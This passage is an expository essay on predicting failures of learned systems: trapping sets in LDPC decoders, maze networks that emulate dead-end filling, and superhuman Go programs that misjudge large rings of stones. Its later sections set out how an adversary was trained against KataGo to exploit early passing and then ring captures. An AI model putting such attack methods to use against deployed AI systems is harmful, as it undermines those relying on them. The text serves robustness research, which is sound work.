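Later in 2003, Tom Richardson introduced the term "trapping set" and a way to estimate failure rates below the reach of simulation. As Butler and Siegel describe it, the method separates out s, the part of the noise that pushes all the bits of a chosen set in the same direction. We fix s at several values, simulate the rest of the noise at random, and measure how often the decoder fails on that set. Then we weight each result by the probability of that value of s:

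P(failure) = ∫ P(failure | s) × p(s) ds

For the Margulis code, most of this integral comes from values of s about five standard deviations from the mean. Noise this strong in a given direction occurs about once in 3.5 million random trials. Richardson's method applies such noise in every trial and corrects for its rarity afterward.

Butler and Siegel refined a faster method that models the messages inside a trapping set as a linear system. In each round, the wrong messages grow by roughly a factor of r, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which messages feed into which. This factor depends only on how the loops in the set are connected. A chain has r = 0 because nothing circulates, and a single ring has r = 1. For the four-bit group above, r is about 1.52, compared with 1.70 for the (12, 4) sets of the Margulis code and 1.76 for the (14, 4) sets. When every bit has three checks,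 r is below 2 for any trapping set with at least one failed check, while the correcting messages from outside roughly double each round. The correcting messages should therefore eventually outweigh the wrong ones unless a limit stops their growth.

Butler and Siegel compared the predicted error floors with simulations of decoders that limit message size. They measured the gap in decibels, where 0.1 dB is about 2% of signal power.

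| Code | Main trapping sets | Gap between predicted and simulated floor |
|---|---|---|
| 640 bits | 64 sets of type (5, 5) | About 0.1 dB |
| Margulis, 2,640 bits | 1,320 sets of type (12, 4) | At most 0.15 dB |
| Ethernet standard, 2,048 bits | 14,272 sets of type (8, 8) | Under 0.1 dB, compared with Richardson's method |
| 155 bits, message limit of 7 | 465 sets of type (8, 2) | At most 0.2 dB |
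| 155 bits, message limit of 25 | 465 sets of type (8, 2) | About 0.9 dB |

The linear model took less than two minutes to compute each prediction. On the Ethernet code, Richardson's method took between 0.9 and 1,300 hours, depending on the message limit. The result in the last row is poor because the model calculated the rate of failures on the (8, 2) sets, which no longer dominated at the higher limit. Only 6.8% of failures occurred on those sets.

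### Searching for the sets

Richardson's method works only for sets we already know about. A long code has too many groups of bits to test them all, but the graph rules out most of them. Cole, Wilson and colleagues, in *A General Method for Finding Low Error Rates of LDPC Codes*, consider codes in which every bit has three checks and every check covers six bits. If a trapping set has more wrong bits than failed checks, and no wrong bit has more than one failed check, then at least one of its bits has no failed checks. Each of that bit's three checks must then cover another wrong bit, so the set contains the bit and one neighbour through each of its checks. In the four-bit example, B is such a bit, and its neighbours are A, C and D.

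A code with 96 bits has 3,321,960 groups of four bits. Only 96 × 5³ = 12,000 of them have the required form, because each bit has three checks and each check connects it to five other bits. This reduction grows with the length of the code.

Cole and colleagues gave each of these groups false evidence, ran the decoder, and recorded the sets on which it got stuck. They then ranked the sets by how much noise it took to cause a failure, using ten decoder runs per set. For a code with 1,008 bits, the search required 126,000 runs. To check the list, they also decoded 600 million messages with random noise. The decoder failed 85 times, and 80 of those failures involved sets on the list. Five sets accounted for 70 of the failures, and the two that caused the most were among those that needed the least noise.

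This test comes close to a true prediction because the search used only the graph and the decoder. It found almost all the failures that appeared in random testing, with about 5,000 times fewer decoder runs. But it missed five, so adding up the rates of the known sets would underestimate the total failure rate.

The last step of their method, importance sampling, works without a complete list. It draws noise from a distribution that makes failures common, and weights each failure by the ratio of its probability density under the true noise to its density under the test noise. Suppose a decoder fails whenever the noise in one direction exceeds five standard deviations. If we shift the average noise to that point, half of all trials fail. Each failure counts for at most 3.7 millionths of a failure, and the weighted average gives the correct rate of about one in 3.5 million. A few thousand trials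 are enough for a good estimate, while ordinary random testing would need hundreds of millions.

The search becomes harder as codes get longer. False evidence on four bits stops working well once codes reach a few thousand bits, so Cole and colleagues had to add weaker false evidence to bits further away. They describe the full method as effective for codes of up to about 10,000 bits.

The method in *On Computing Error Floor LDPC Codes* lists the short cycles in the graph, adds the nodes around each one, and tests every pattern of errors within that region to find the smallest ones that make the decoder fail. It applies to channels that flip individual bits and takes six orders of magnitude less computation than random simulation.

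### When the decoder changes

*Controlling the Error Floor in LDPC Decoding* (2012) notes that trapping sets depend on the channel and the decoding algorithm as well as the graph. In the four-bit example, changing only the message limit changed whether the decoder failed.

Butler and Siegel found the same effect in the Margulis code. Their version of belief propagation, which put practically no limit on the size of the decoder's internal messages, showed no error floor down to about one failure in 55 million transmitted messages. Those simulations took 8,600 hours and produced 154 failures, only one of which was a (14, 4) set. Using Richardson's method, they estimated that the two known types of set would cause about two failures in 100 billion transmitted messages with the new decoder at a signal strength of 2.8 dB, about five orders of magnitude below earlier results at the same signal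 strength. They conclude that loops and limits on internal message size together produced the published floors.

The (12, 4) sets caused 4.6 times as many failures as the (14, 4) sets with a limit of 7, but only 0.4 times as many with no limit. Most of the remaining failures occurred on larger and more varied groups of bits. A list of one decoder's failures can therefore be a poor guide to another's, even when both run nominally the same algorithm on the same graph. Predictions about trained networks could have the same problem, because we usually know the network's algorithm only approximately.

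### Decoders with trained weights

In work that began in 2016, Eliya Nachmani and colleagues turned belief propagation into a neural network. Each round of messages becomes a pair of layers, and training sets weights that strengthen or weaken individual messages. The connections between the layers follow the code's graph. If all the weights are 1, the min-sum version is the ordinary min-sum decoder.

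Training changes the strength of the messages but doesn't remove the loops, so we should expect trapping sets to survive unless the training data pushes the weights to correct for them. Kwak, Yun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Boosting Learning for LDPC Codes to Improve the Error-Floor Performance*, using a 576-bit code from the WiMAX wireless standard. They first trained a 20-round decoder in the usual way, on random messages at signal strengths between 2 and 4 dB. In that range it beat both ordinary min-sum and min-sum with a single fixed weight. At 4.5 dB, in the error floor, it was worse than ordinary min-sum, and most of its remaining failures had only a few wrong bits, which is typical of small trapping sets.

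Adding messages at 4.5 dB to the training data had almost no effect on the failures. The decoder already corrected nearly all of these messages, so the average error was close to zero and left training little to improve. A failure can thus persist even when the training data covers the conditions in which it occurs.

Kwak and colleagues therefore collected 60,000 messages that the first decoder had failed to correct at 4.5 dB, and used most of them to train ten further decoding rounds. These rounds corrected 68.5% of the failures set aside for testing. With training failures from 3.5 dB instead, the extra rounds reduced the failure rate by only 23%. The number of wrong bits varies widely among failures at that signal strength, and few of these failures resemble the small groups that cause the floor. Training a larger network on ordinary data did not help much either.

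The best version ran for 50 rounds and treated failed checks differently from satisfied ones. Treating them differently fits the four-bit example, where correcting messages could enter the group only through the two failed checks. With 90 trained weights in its last 30 rounds, this version matched a network with 3,360. On codes from the WiMAX, Wi-Fi and 5G standards, the floor began at a failure rate more than 100 times lower than with the fixed-weight decoder. The curves showed no severe floor down to one failure in 10 million messages. Kwak and colleagues did not test lower rates, so a new floor could exist below that.

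Decoders trained in the usual way therefore inherit the kind of failure the theory predicts. However, this experiment does not show whether one could have used the theory to identify individual trapping sets in advance, because Kwak and colleagues found their training examples by running the decoder and collecting its failures. They argue that listing trapping sets is feasible only for short codes. Other researchers have trained decoders for short codes directly on listed sets, which is closer to using theory to choose training data.

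A follow-up, *Boosted Neural Decoders* (2024), extends the training on failures to more codes. Collecting rare failures requires many decoder runs, so it reuses what was learned on one code to reduce the training needed on others. Engineers can also avoid bad structures by choosing a different graph. In *Construction and Decoding of Quantum Margulis Codes*, Pacenti, Chytas and Vasic (2025) designed codes for quantum computers that an untrained min-sum decoder can handle efficiently under a simple noise model. A related family of codes needs an extra decoding step, and they attribute the difference to the graph.

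### Why decoding is a favourable case

The graph of a code is the same for every message, so engineers can search it once and reuse the results while the code and decoder stay the same. In Go, the connections between stones change with every move. Engineers also know the decoder's rules and have a good model of the noise, so they can convert a list of dangerous sets into a failure rate. Nobody has a comparable model of the positions a Go opponent might choose.

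Trained decoders keep most of these advantages because their designers built belief propagation into the network. A general-purpose network, such as a transformer trained to decode, has to learn its own method, which makes it more like the Go programs. If such a network failed on a code's trapping sets, that would be much stronger evidence that theory can predict learned failures. Kwak and colleagues left transformers out of their error-floor comparison, so their results don't show whether this happens.

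## Maze networks trained only on mazes without loops

A maze-solving network has to find its own method, unlike the neural decoders. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2026) tested two networks that other researchers had trained only on mazes without loops. On mazes with loops, one network made almost exactly the same mistakes as dead-end filling, a textbook procedure that repeatedly blocks cells with only one open neighbour. But the network also failed on some loop-free mazes that dead-end filling solves.

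### Why the training mazes had no loops

*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) introduced the maze task. The input is an image with white passages, black walls and coloured squares for the start and the goal. The network must label every square as on or off the shortest path, and a single wrong square counts as a failure.

Their generator begins with a grid of cells and a wall between every pair of neighbours. It moves to a random unvisited neighbouring cell, removing the wall in between, and steps back when it has visited all the neighbouring cells. Because it removes a wall only to enter a new cell, it never closes a loop, so every maze is a tree.

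Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues computed the correct answers with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method that also works on mazes with loops. But in a maze without loops, the only route is also the shortest, so a network could solve the training mazes without comparing route lengths.

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, then tested whether a network could solve larger mazes than it had trained on. They used recurrent networks, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so a user can run them for more iterations on harder problems. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of a set of 13 × 13 mazes. With five more iterations, they could solve 70% or more.

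When such networks ran for much longer, their answers got much worse. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) fixed this with two changes. The network receives the original image again at every iteration, so information about the maze can't be lost. Training also starts from partial solutions, which the network produces by running for a random number of iterations. This discourages it from learning steps that work only at one point in the run.

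The improved networks solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes on average, and 74 out of 100 mazes at 201 × 201. Twenty of the other 26 answers had only one wrong pixel. When Bansal and colleagues erased a network's internal state after 50 iterations, it solved the maze again from the image. They concluded that training had produced a scalable algorithm. *Deep Thinking Systems* (Schwarzschild, 2023) shows an 801 × 801 maze that one of these networks solved. But all of these mazes were trees, so the tests could not show whether the algorithm would work on mazes with loops.

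### DT-Net and PI-Net

Knutson and colleagues took the best network from each of two projects. One was DT-Net, the recurrent network by Bansal and colleagues. Each of its layers combines a square's state with those of the surrounding squares, using the same weights at every position in the image and at every iteration. This is close to standard message passing, although DT-Net can weight neighboring squares differently depending on their direction.

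*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) introduced PI-Net, which uses a solver to look for an internal state that another pass through the layers would leave unchanged. Training encouraged the network to reach the same final state from any starting state. Anil and colleagues found that networks with this property made better use of extra computation on harder problems.

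Both networks have 0.78 million parameters and learned from the same 50,000 mazes of 9 × 9 squares. The squares include the walls between cells, so each maze has only 5 × 5 cells. None of these mazes had a loop, and the start was always a dead end.

Knutson and colleagues first varied only maze size, testing 100 loop-free mazes at each of ten sizes from 9 × 9 to 99 × 99. DT-Net solved every maze when given 3,000 iterations. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller sizes but got worse beyond 59 × 59. PI-Net's results also depended on a solver setting. It failed on every 49 × 49 maze with what was apparently the original value, so Knutson and colleagues raised the value for their tests.

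### Dead-end filling on a small maze

In each round, dead-end filling blocks every open cell that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. It stops when no such cell is left, and the cells that are still open are its answer. In this maze of nine cells, lines mark the open passages, A is the start and I is the goal:

```
A - B - C
    |   |
D - E   F
|       |
G - H   I
```

Apart from the start and the goal, H is the only dead end, so the procedure blocks it first. That leaves G with only one open neighbour, so the procedure blocks G next, then D and then E. After these four rounds, only A, B, C, F and I are left, and they form the correct path.

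Repeatedly blocking dead ends works on any tree. Each block leaves a smaller tree, and when no dead ends remain, only the start and the goal can have a single open neighbour, so the remaining tree is the path between them.

If we open the wall between E and H, the cells D, E, G and H form a loop. The loop is on a side branch, so the correct path stays the same. But H now has two open neighbours, so the procedure has nothing to block and returns all nine cells. The two mazes form a minimal pair, since they differ by one wall and have the same correct answer.

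Opening the wall between E and F instead puts a loop on the route. The procedure blocks H, G and D, then stops, leaving both ways around the loop open.

| Extra opening | Correct answer | Answer from dead-end filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, F, I | A, B, C, F, I |
| E to H | A, B, C, F, I | All nine cells |
| E to F | A, B, C, F, I or A, B, E, F, I | A, B, C, E, F, I |

The procedure leaves every loop intact in the answer, whatever its size or position. Each cell on a loop has two neighbours on the same loop, and the procedure can block the cell only after blocking at least one of them. It can therefore never block a first cell on the loop.

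The procedure fails because it treats everything outside a dead end as part of the path, which is valid only on a tree. The failure is not due to double counting, since each cell stores only whether it is open, its count of open neighbours is correct, and further rounds change nothing. A local rule gets stuck here because a loop unrolls into an endless corridor, which has no dead end from which the blocking could start.

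Message passing can solve mazes with loops if each cell tracks its shortest known distances from the start and from the goal, and passes both to its neighbors. Once the distances stop changing, a cell lies on a shortest path exactly when its two distances add up to the length of that path. If several paths tie, the network also needs a way to choose one. So a network that leaves loops in its answer has learned an unsuitable rule, and the error isn't due to a limit on what message passing can express.

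### What researchers knew before the loop tests

The idea that such networks fill dead ends came from work on mazes without loops. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes work at the research organisation FAR AI in February 2023. The researcher trained a network using Bansal and colleagues' design on 9 × 9 mazes, ran it on a 33 × 33 maze, and plotted its output over 40 iterations. Dead ends turned dark first, and the darkness spread back along the corridors. At each junction, the network seemed to wait until it had settled all but one of the branches. According to the post, this wait always ends because the maze is a tree.

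*Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, states the same blocking rule in one sentence for a recurrent maze network. It also describes a plan to train transformers on loop-free mazes and test them on mazes with loops. Ivanitskiy later worked with Knutson on the tests of DT-Net and PI-Net.

The blocking rule implies that loops will stay in the answer and that extra iterations won't remove them. Neither post draws this conclusion, but a reader could have used the rule to predict the failure without testing the network on any maze with loops.

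The prediction would have depended on the exact wording of the rule. In FAR AI's version, a cell at a junction waits for its branches to settle, and the path spreads from the start and the goal. With the wall between E and H open, this version marks A, B, C, F and I as the path and never settles the loop, because E keeps waiting for either D or H. The simple blocking rule leaves the loop open, so it includes the loop in the answer. Both versions give the same final answer on every loop-free maze, so those answers alone could not show which version describes the network.

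### Agreement on mistakes

To add loops, Knutson and colleagues generated a tree as before and then opened each remaining wall with probability p. A 9 × 9 maze has 40 possible openings between neighbouring cells. The tree uses 24 of them and leaves 16 walls, so the chance of at least one loop is 1 − (1 − p)^16. Larger mazes have many more remaining walls, so a loop is more likely for the same p.

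| Chance of opening each remaining wall | 9 × 9 mazes with a loop | 29 × 29 mazes with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 81% | Over 99.9% |

Dead-end filling fails on every maze with a loop, so its accuracy equals the share of mazes without one. If a network follows the same rule, its accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes should drop to about 85% at p = 0.01 and 19% at p = 0.1.

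DT-Net's accuracy fell rapidly as p rose above zero, and PI-Net's fell almost identically. According to Knutson and colleagues, both networks failed on any maze with a loop. Running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations did not change its answers, although extra iterations had been essential for solving large loop-free mazes.

Knutson and colleagues noticed that the loops remained in DT-Net's answers, which suggested that the network was using dead-end filling. To test this, they programmed the procedure and compared its answers with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and values of p. The answers were identical on 98.8% of the mazes, including those where both were wrong.

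DT-Net's agreement with dead-end filling matters most where both give wrong answers. All correct methods give the same answer on a loop-free maze, so agreement there is little evidence of which one the network uses. On a maze with a loop, a network could fail in many ways, such as returning a longer route, a path with a gap or only part of the loop. Dead-end filling gives one specific wrong answer, and DT-Net nearly always matched it on every square.

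Knutson and colleagues found that DT-Net fails on loops before they could explain why, so they did not predict the failures. Their explanation then predicted the network's exact output on many further mazes, which is a much more demanding test than predicting whether accuracy falls.

It still tests only the outputs. A network could reach the same final answer through different steps, so Knutson and colleagues say that DT-Net "emulates" dead-end filling. They cite earlier work by Schwarzschild and others as some evidence that the intermediate steps also match.

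PI-Net's exact agreement with dead-end filling was low, but its answers usually looked similar. On large mazes and mazes with many loops, it tended to leave out a few stretches that dead-end filling would keep. Exact agreement requires every square to match, so such an answer counts as a complete disagreement. PI-Net may therefore have learned a rougher version of the same rule, but this is harder to establish because the missing stretches would need a separate explanation.

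These failures are easy to detect by checking the answer. On a valid path, every cell except the two ends has exactly two neighbours on the path. When the wall between E and H is open, dead-end filling leaves B with three neighbours on the path. This check doesn't require knowing the correct solution, just as a receiver can detect a corrupted message from its failed parity checks. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances is a single number, so it can't be checked this way.

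Whether these networks' internal state settles is a poor guide to their accuracy, even on loop-free mazes. Knutson and colleagues ran both networks for 3,400 iterations and examined the last 400. DT-Net ended up alternating between two internal states on most mazes but still solved every maze in the size test. PI-Net settled on a single state for every 69 × 69 maze, but some of its answers were wrong. This differs from belief propagation on a single loop, where slow convergence indicates a large error.

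### A start cell with several open neighbours

In every training maze, the start was a dead end. Knutson and colleagues also tested loop-free mazes in which the start could be almost any cell, and dead-end filling solves these too. Suppose we move the start in the small maze from A to B, which has three open neighbours. The procedure then blocks A as an ordinary dead end, blocks H, G, D and E as before, and leaves the correct path from B to I.

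Both networks had perfect accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes when the start was always a dead end. When the start could also have several open neighbours, DT-Net's accuracy dropped to 0.72 and PI-Net's to 0.94. These figures include some mazes with dead-end starts, so accuracy on the unfamiliar starts alone must have been lower. Accuracy fell steadily as the start's number of open neighbours rose from one to four. The share of failures stayed about the same on larger mazes, and extra iterations did not help.

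Knutson and colleagues found that the mistakes were often in or next to the start cell. Some answers had only one or two wrong pixels, while others were missing large parts of the path. The researchers saw no clear difference between the mazes the networks solved and those they failed to solve.

Dead-end filling is always correct on loop-free mazes, so DT-Net's accuracy on them is also its rate of agreement with the procedure. This rate was 98.8% when size and loops varied but only 72% on 9 × 9 mazes when the start varied. DT-Net's departure from dead-end filling could not show up in the 143,000 mazes because they all had dead-end starts.

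This makes it risky to name an algorithm from behaviour alone. Calling the network's algorithm "dead-end filling" implies that the network handles every input that dead-end filling does, which it may not. Someone who relied on the 98.8% figure would have correctly predicted that the network fails on loops, but wrongly predicted that it succeeds on unfamiliar starts. Knutson and colleagues conclude that DT-Net has learned dead-end filling only approximately.

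Listing the input features that never varied in training would have given a reason to test the start cell. The list would include both the absence of loops and the single open neighbour at the start. The theory of message passing on loops would not have suggested this test, since these mazes are trees. Someone who knew the candidate algorithm could also predict that the network would fail on mazes with loops and succeed on starts with more than one open neighbour. The second prediction was wrong, which showed that the network differs from the algorithm.

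Examining the network's internals could reveal such differences more directly. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) partly explains how a recurrent network plays Sokoban, a box-pushing game. It identifies parts of the internal state that store future moves and examines the weights that connect them. A similar analysis of DT-Net might show how it treats the start cell and whether it relies on there being only one way out.

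### Retraining with a few loops

Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9 × 9 mazes with p set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99. They reused DT-Net's design but replaced PI-Net with IT-Net, a simpler network of the same general type, because they had difficulty adapting the original training code. For comparison, they trained FF-Net, an ordinary 30-layer network that cannot run for longer on harder mazes. Each training run used 100,000 mazes, a tenth of which they set aside for validation.

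Raising p in the training mazes from 0 to 0.01 sharply increased overall accuracy on test mazes of various sizes and values of p, especially for DT-Net. At p = 0.01, only about 15% of the training mazes (roughly 13,000 out of 90,000) contain a loop. Knutson (2025), in *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes*, interprets the jump in accuracy as a sign that the network had switched to emulating a different algorithm.

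Part of the improvement was to be expected, because most of the test mazes had loops and the new training data resembled them more closely. A share of 15% would also be enough to discourage dead-end filling, because a network that used this rule would give a wrong answer on about one training maze in seven, and training would push it strongly toward a different rule. In the error-correcting codes, by contrast, the decoder already corrected nearly all the added training messages, and they had little effect.

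When trained with p = 0, DT-Net still solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly. Raising p added loops to the training mazes and improved overall accuracy, but it weakened the networks' ability to generalize to mazes larger than 9 × 9, which had made them impressive.

One possible reason is that the new networks learned to handle only the loops that fit in a 9 × 9 maze. No loop there can pass through more than 24 cells, but larger mazes allow much longer ones. A network that recognised small loops by their shape would do well in training without having a general method. To test this, one could place the same small loop in mazes of increasing size and, separately, enlarge the loop in a maze of fixed size.

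Ties between paths may also have made a clean algorithm harder to learn. In the small maze with E and F joined, two paths are equally short, but the training answer shows only one. If the choice of path is effectively random, the network reduces its average training error by giving squares on both branches intermediate scores. Converting each score to a yes or no can then select both branches or neither, so the output is not a valid path.

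Knutson and colleagues could not identify an algorithm in any of the retrained networks. They found no clear pattern in the sizes and values of p at which the networks succeeded, except that accuracy fell as the test mazes became less like the training mazes. DT-Net's original wrong answers suggested dead-end filling because every loop remained in full, but the retrained networks' wrong answers were less consistent and did not suggest any known procedure.

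Correct answers can't identify the algorithm either. When the shortest path is unique, searching outwards from the start and comparing distances from both ends give the same path. We could tell the two methods apart by their answers only on inputs where at least one fails in a characteristic way. The comparison that worked for DT-Net therefore depends on having a flawed candidate algorithm whose errors are easy to recognise.

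When trained only on mazes without loops, IT-Net solved mazes with loops better than the other networks trained on the same kind of data. In one published example, it found a valid path of length 11 through a maze with loops whose shortest path had length 8. So training without loops does not always produce dead-end filling or determine how a network behaves on loops. The network's design and training method can also affect which rule it learns. Knutson and colleagues trained many other models, and none gave clear evidence of having learned an algorithm.

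The retraining experiments don't show how rare loops can be before training stops correcting the error. Even the lowest setting above zero, p = 0.001, puts a loop in about 1.6% of the training mazes, or roughly 1,400 of them. Wu estimated that large contested rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of Go games, so the maze results are only a rough guide to what adding rare ring positions to Go training would achieve.

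## How superhuman Go programs misjudge rings of stones

Unlike the maze networks, whose training data had no loops, KataGo trained on games that included rings of stones. But large rings at risk of capture were so rare that KataGo could become much stronger than any human without learning to judge them. Researchers exposed this weakness in 2022 with a method that looked for mistakes in general and made no reference to rings.

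### Groups, eyes and capturing races

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty (an empty point next to it along a line). The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent can play inside an eye only when that fills the group's last liberty, and one stone cannot fill two eyes. When two opposing groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, they are in a capturing race, and the outcome depends on how many liberties each has left.

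Suppose a white ring encloses a black group, and other black stones surround the ring. The ring and the inner group have eight liberties each and share none, and it is White's turn. If White starts filling the inner group's liberties now, White captures it with one liberty to spare, but if White plays elsewhere even once, Black captures the ring first.

A program that counted 16 liberties for the ring would calculate that White could safely play elsewhere eight times, so it would have no reason to defend until long after the race was lost. A strong program could lose a game this way after a miscount like the 25 liberties in the earlier ring of twelve stones.

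### KataGo's network and search

Given a board position, KataGo's network mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. A tree search then tries promising moves, runs the network on the resulting positions, and examines the best-looking lines more deeply. KataGo measures search effort in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

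The network learns from games that KataGo plays against itself. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes the training as a feedback loop. The search chooses better moves than the network alone, the network learns to predict those moves and the winner of each game, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

This loop corrects a mistake only if the search or the opponent exposes it. In self-play, both sides use the same network, so if it overrates rings, the side with the ring will not defend it and the other side will not rate an attack as worthwhile.

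Search only partly solves the problem, because it uses the same network to judge future positions. While the ring is still on the board, the network can misjudge it in every line the search explores. The search gets clear evidence of the danger only from lines that reach or nearly reach the capture. With eight liberties to fill and players alternating, the capture is about fifteen moves away, and the search may use most of its visits on other moves.

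### An opponent trained to find mistakes

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary in a similar way to KataGo, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo's network instead of itself. The adversary learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could look for moves that work against KataGo specifically. The adversary could run the network on any position but had no access to the weights.

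The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against a strong opponent, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early version of KataGo. As it improved, they used stronger versions and then gave KataGo more search.

The first successful adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, not by using rings. The early pass ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. After Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule against early passing to KataGo, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

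A new adversary, trained against the defended version of KataGo, learned to capture rings of stones. It first builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring, fills its liberties and captures it. Its training used 2,223 V100 GPU-days, about 14% of the computing used to train the KataGo network it attacked.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
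|---|---|---|
| None, with the passing rule | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, with the passing rule | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits, without the passing rule | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits, without the passing rule | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits, without the passing rule | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. More search helps, but KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million visits, where a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

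KataGo was usually more than 99% confident of winning games it went on to lose, though in some of them its estimate swung wildly before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed more gradually. KataGo's confidence gave no useful warning of the danger, but a second program that evaluated the position differently could have.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who would lose badly to KataGo. Ranking programs by their results against one another would therefore not reveal the weakness unless one of them happened to play for rings.

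### Humans and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people were running. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat almost any opponent. The attack also worked against KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each.

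The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it often planned for the wrong moves. These win rates may therefore greatly understate the weakness of the other programs.

Wu tested the weakness more directly by giving positions with rings to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo. All three badly misjudged them, as KataGo had. Human players have also used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. Since separate teams built these programs, a bug in KataGo's code is an unlikely cause. But the programs all use convolutional networks and training by self-play, so comparing them can't show which of these features matters.

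### Wu's explanation

Wu's explanation starts from the fact that each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points, except through KataGo's whole-board summaries. Training adjusts all the layers to reduce the final prediction error, and no layer is explicitly trained to find whole groups or count their liberties.

A simple way to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals along the group, as in the earlier example of twelve stones. If the group branches like a tree, the totals from different branches cover different liberties, so the network can add them correctly. In a large ring, it counts the same liberties again unless it also records where each one came from, or which parts of the ring a total has already passed through.

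Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. If that is right, training would have rewarded this more complex method very little. In professional tournaments and leagues, a notable case occurs only once every few years and usually makes the news among Go fans.

A simple estimate suggests that the training signal would be weak. A common measure of error for win predictions is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual winner. A network that gives the winner only 1% has a large error of 4.6, but if this happened in one game in 1,000, it would raise the average error by less than 0.005. A more complex method that fixed these games but made predictions for ordinary positions even slightly worse could easily increase the average error overall.

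KataGo may still have had many examples of these rings to learn from. Its public training run has produced about 106 million games since November 2020, according to KataGo's training site. If only one game in 10,000 contained a large weak ring, more than 10,000 games would have included one. A human can understand the idea from a few examples, but the effect of these games on training depends on the share of the total error that the rings cause.

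Wu expects small rings to cause no trouble. The network also has to recognise them to tell whether a group has two eyes, so the explanation predicts failures on large rings in particular.

Wu's stated confidence of more than 70% applies more to the general explanation, which combines local computation and rare data, than to the exact liberty count. Wu estimated the frequency of rings largely from human games, and rings could be more or less common in self-play.

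### A second local rule that fails on loops

In the later Go Magic interview, Wu emphasizes eyes more and says that people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake. An eye is false when the stones around it do not form a single secure group. The opponent can threaten one part of them, and the owner must fill the eye to save that part.

Players often recognise a false eye by checking the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent controls at least two of them, the eye is usually false. This rule can fail when the stones form a loop that passes through two such eyes, a shape Go players call a two-headed dragon. Each part of the loop borders both eyes, so it still has a liberty at one eye if the other is filled, and the group is safe even though both eyes look false.

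The diagonal rule has the same basic weakness as the running totals. It uses only the surroundings of one point and relies on the assumption that the stones on either side don't meet again further away. That assumption holds for a tree-shaped group but can fail for a loop.

But counting liberties twice makes a ring look safer than it is, while the diagonal rule makes a safe ring look dead. KataGo lost its rings because it misjudged them as safe, which fits the liberty explanation better. A network could use both rules, and then the direction of its error would depend on whether eyes or liberties decided the position. Tests that measure only whether the network misjudges a ring would not reveal that direction.

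### Adding rings to the training games

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. They later added positions found by online players, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The other games continued as before, which protected KataGo's strength in normal play.

Wu reported that the network's judgements of many ring positions changed greatly within two months and were still improving. If such a small addition could have this effect, large rings must have been much rarer in the earlier training games. This supports the rare-data part of the explanation, but it doesn't show what the network learned to do with rings.

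By May 2023, the repair seemed to have worked. The project page *Early adversarial training* reports that a KataGo network from that month, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games. With just 32 visits per move, KataGo won all 50 test games.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. After about half as much computing as its original training used, it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but now built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

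A correct method for counting liberties should work equally well in both places. Moving the ring also changes the surrounding stones and the fight around it, so position alone may not explain the adversary's recovery. But the result suggests that the network learned to handle certain ring fights without learning a general method for rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks that had received more than twice as much of this training. They again let the adversary learn from games against the repaired network. The table combines their results with the earlier results for May 2023 and figures from the project page *Positional adversarial training*.

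| KataGo network | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | No search | 6% |
| May 2023 | Trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Trained further | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Trained further again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Trained further again | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | New version with larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |

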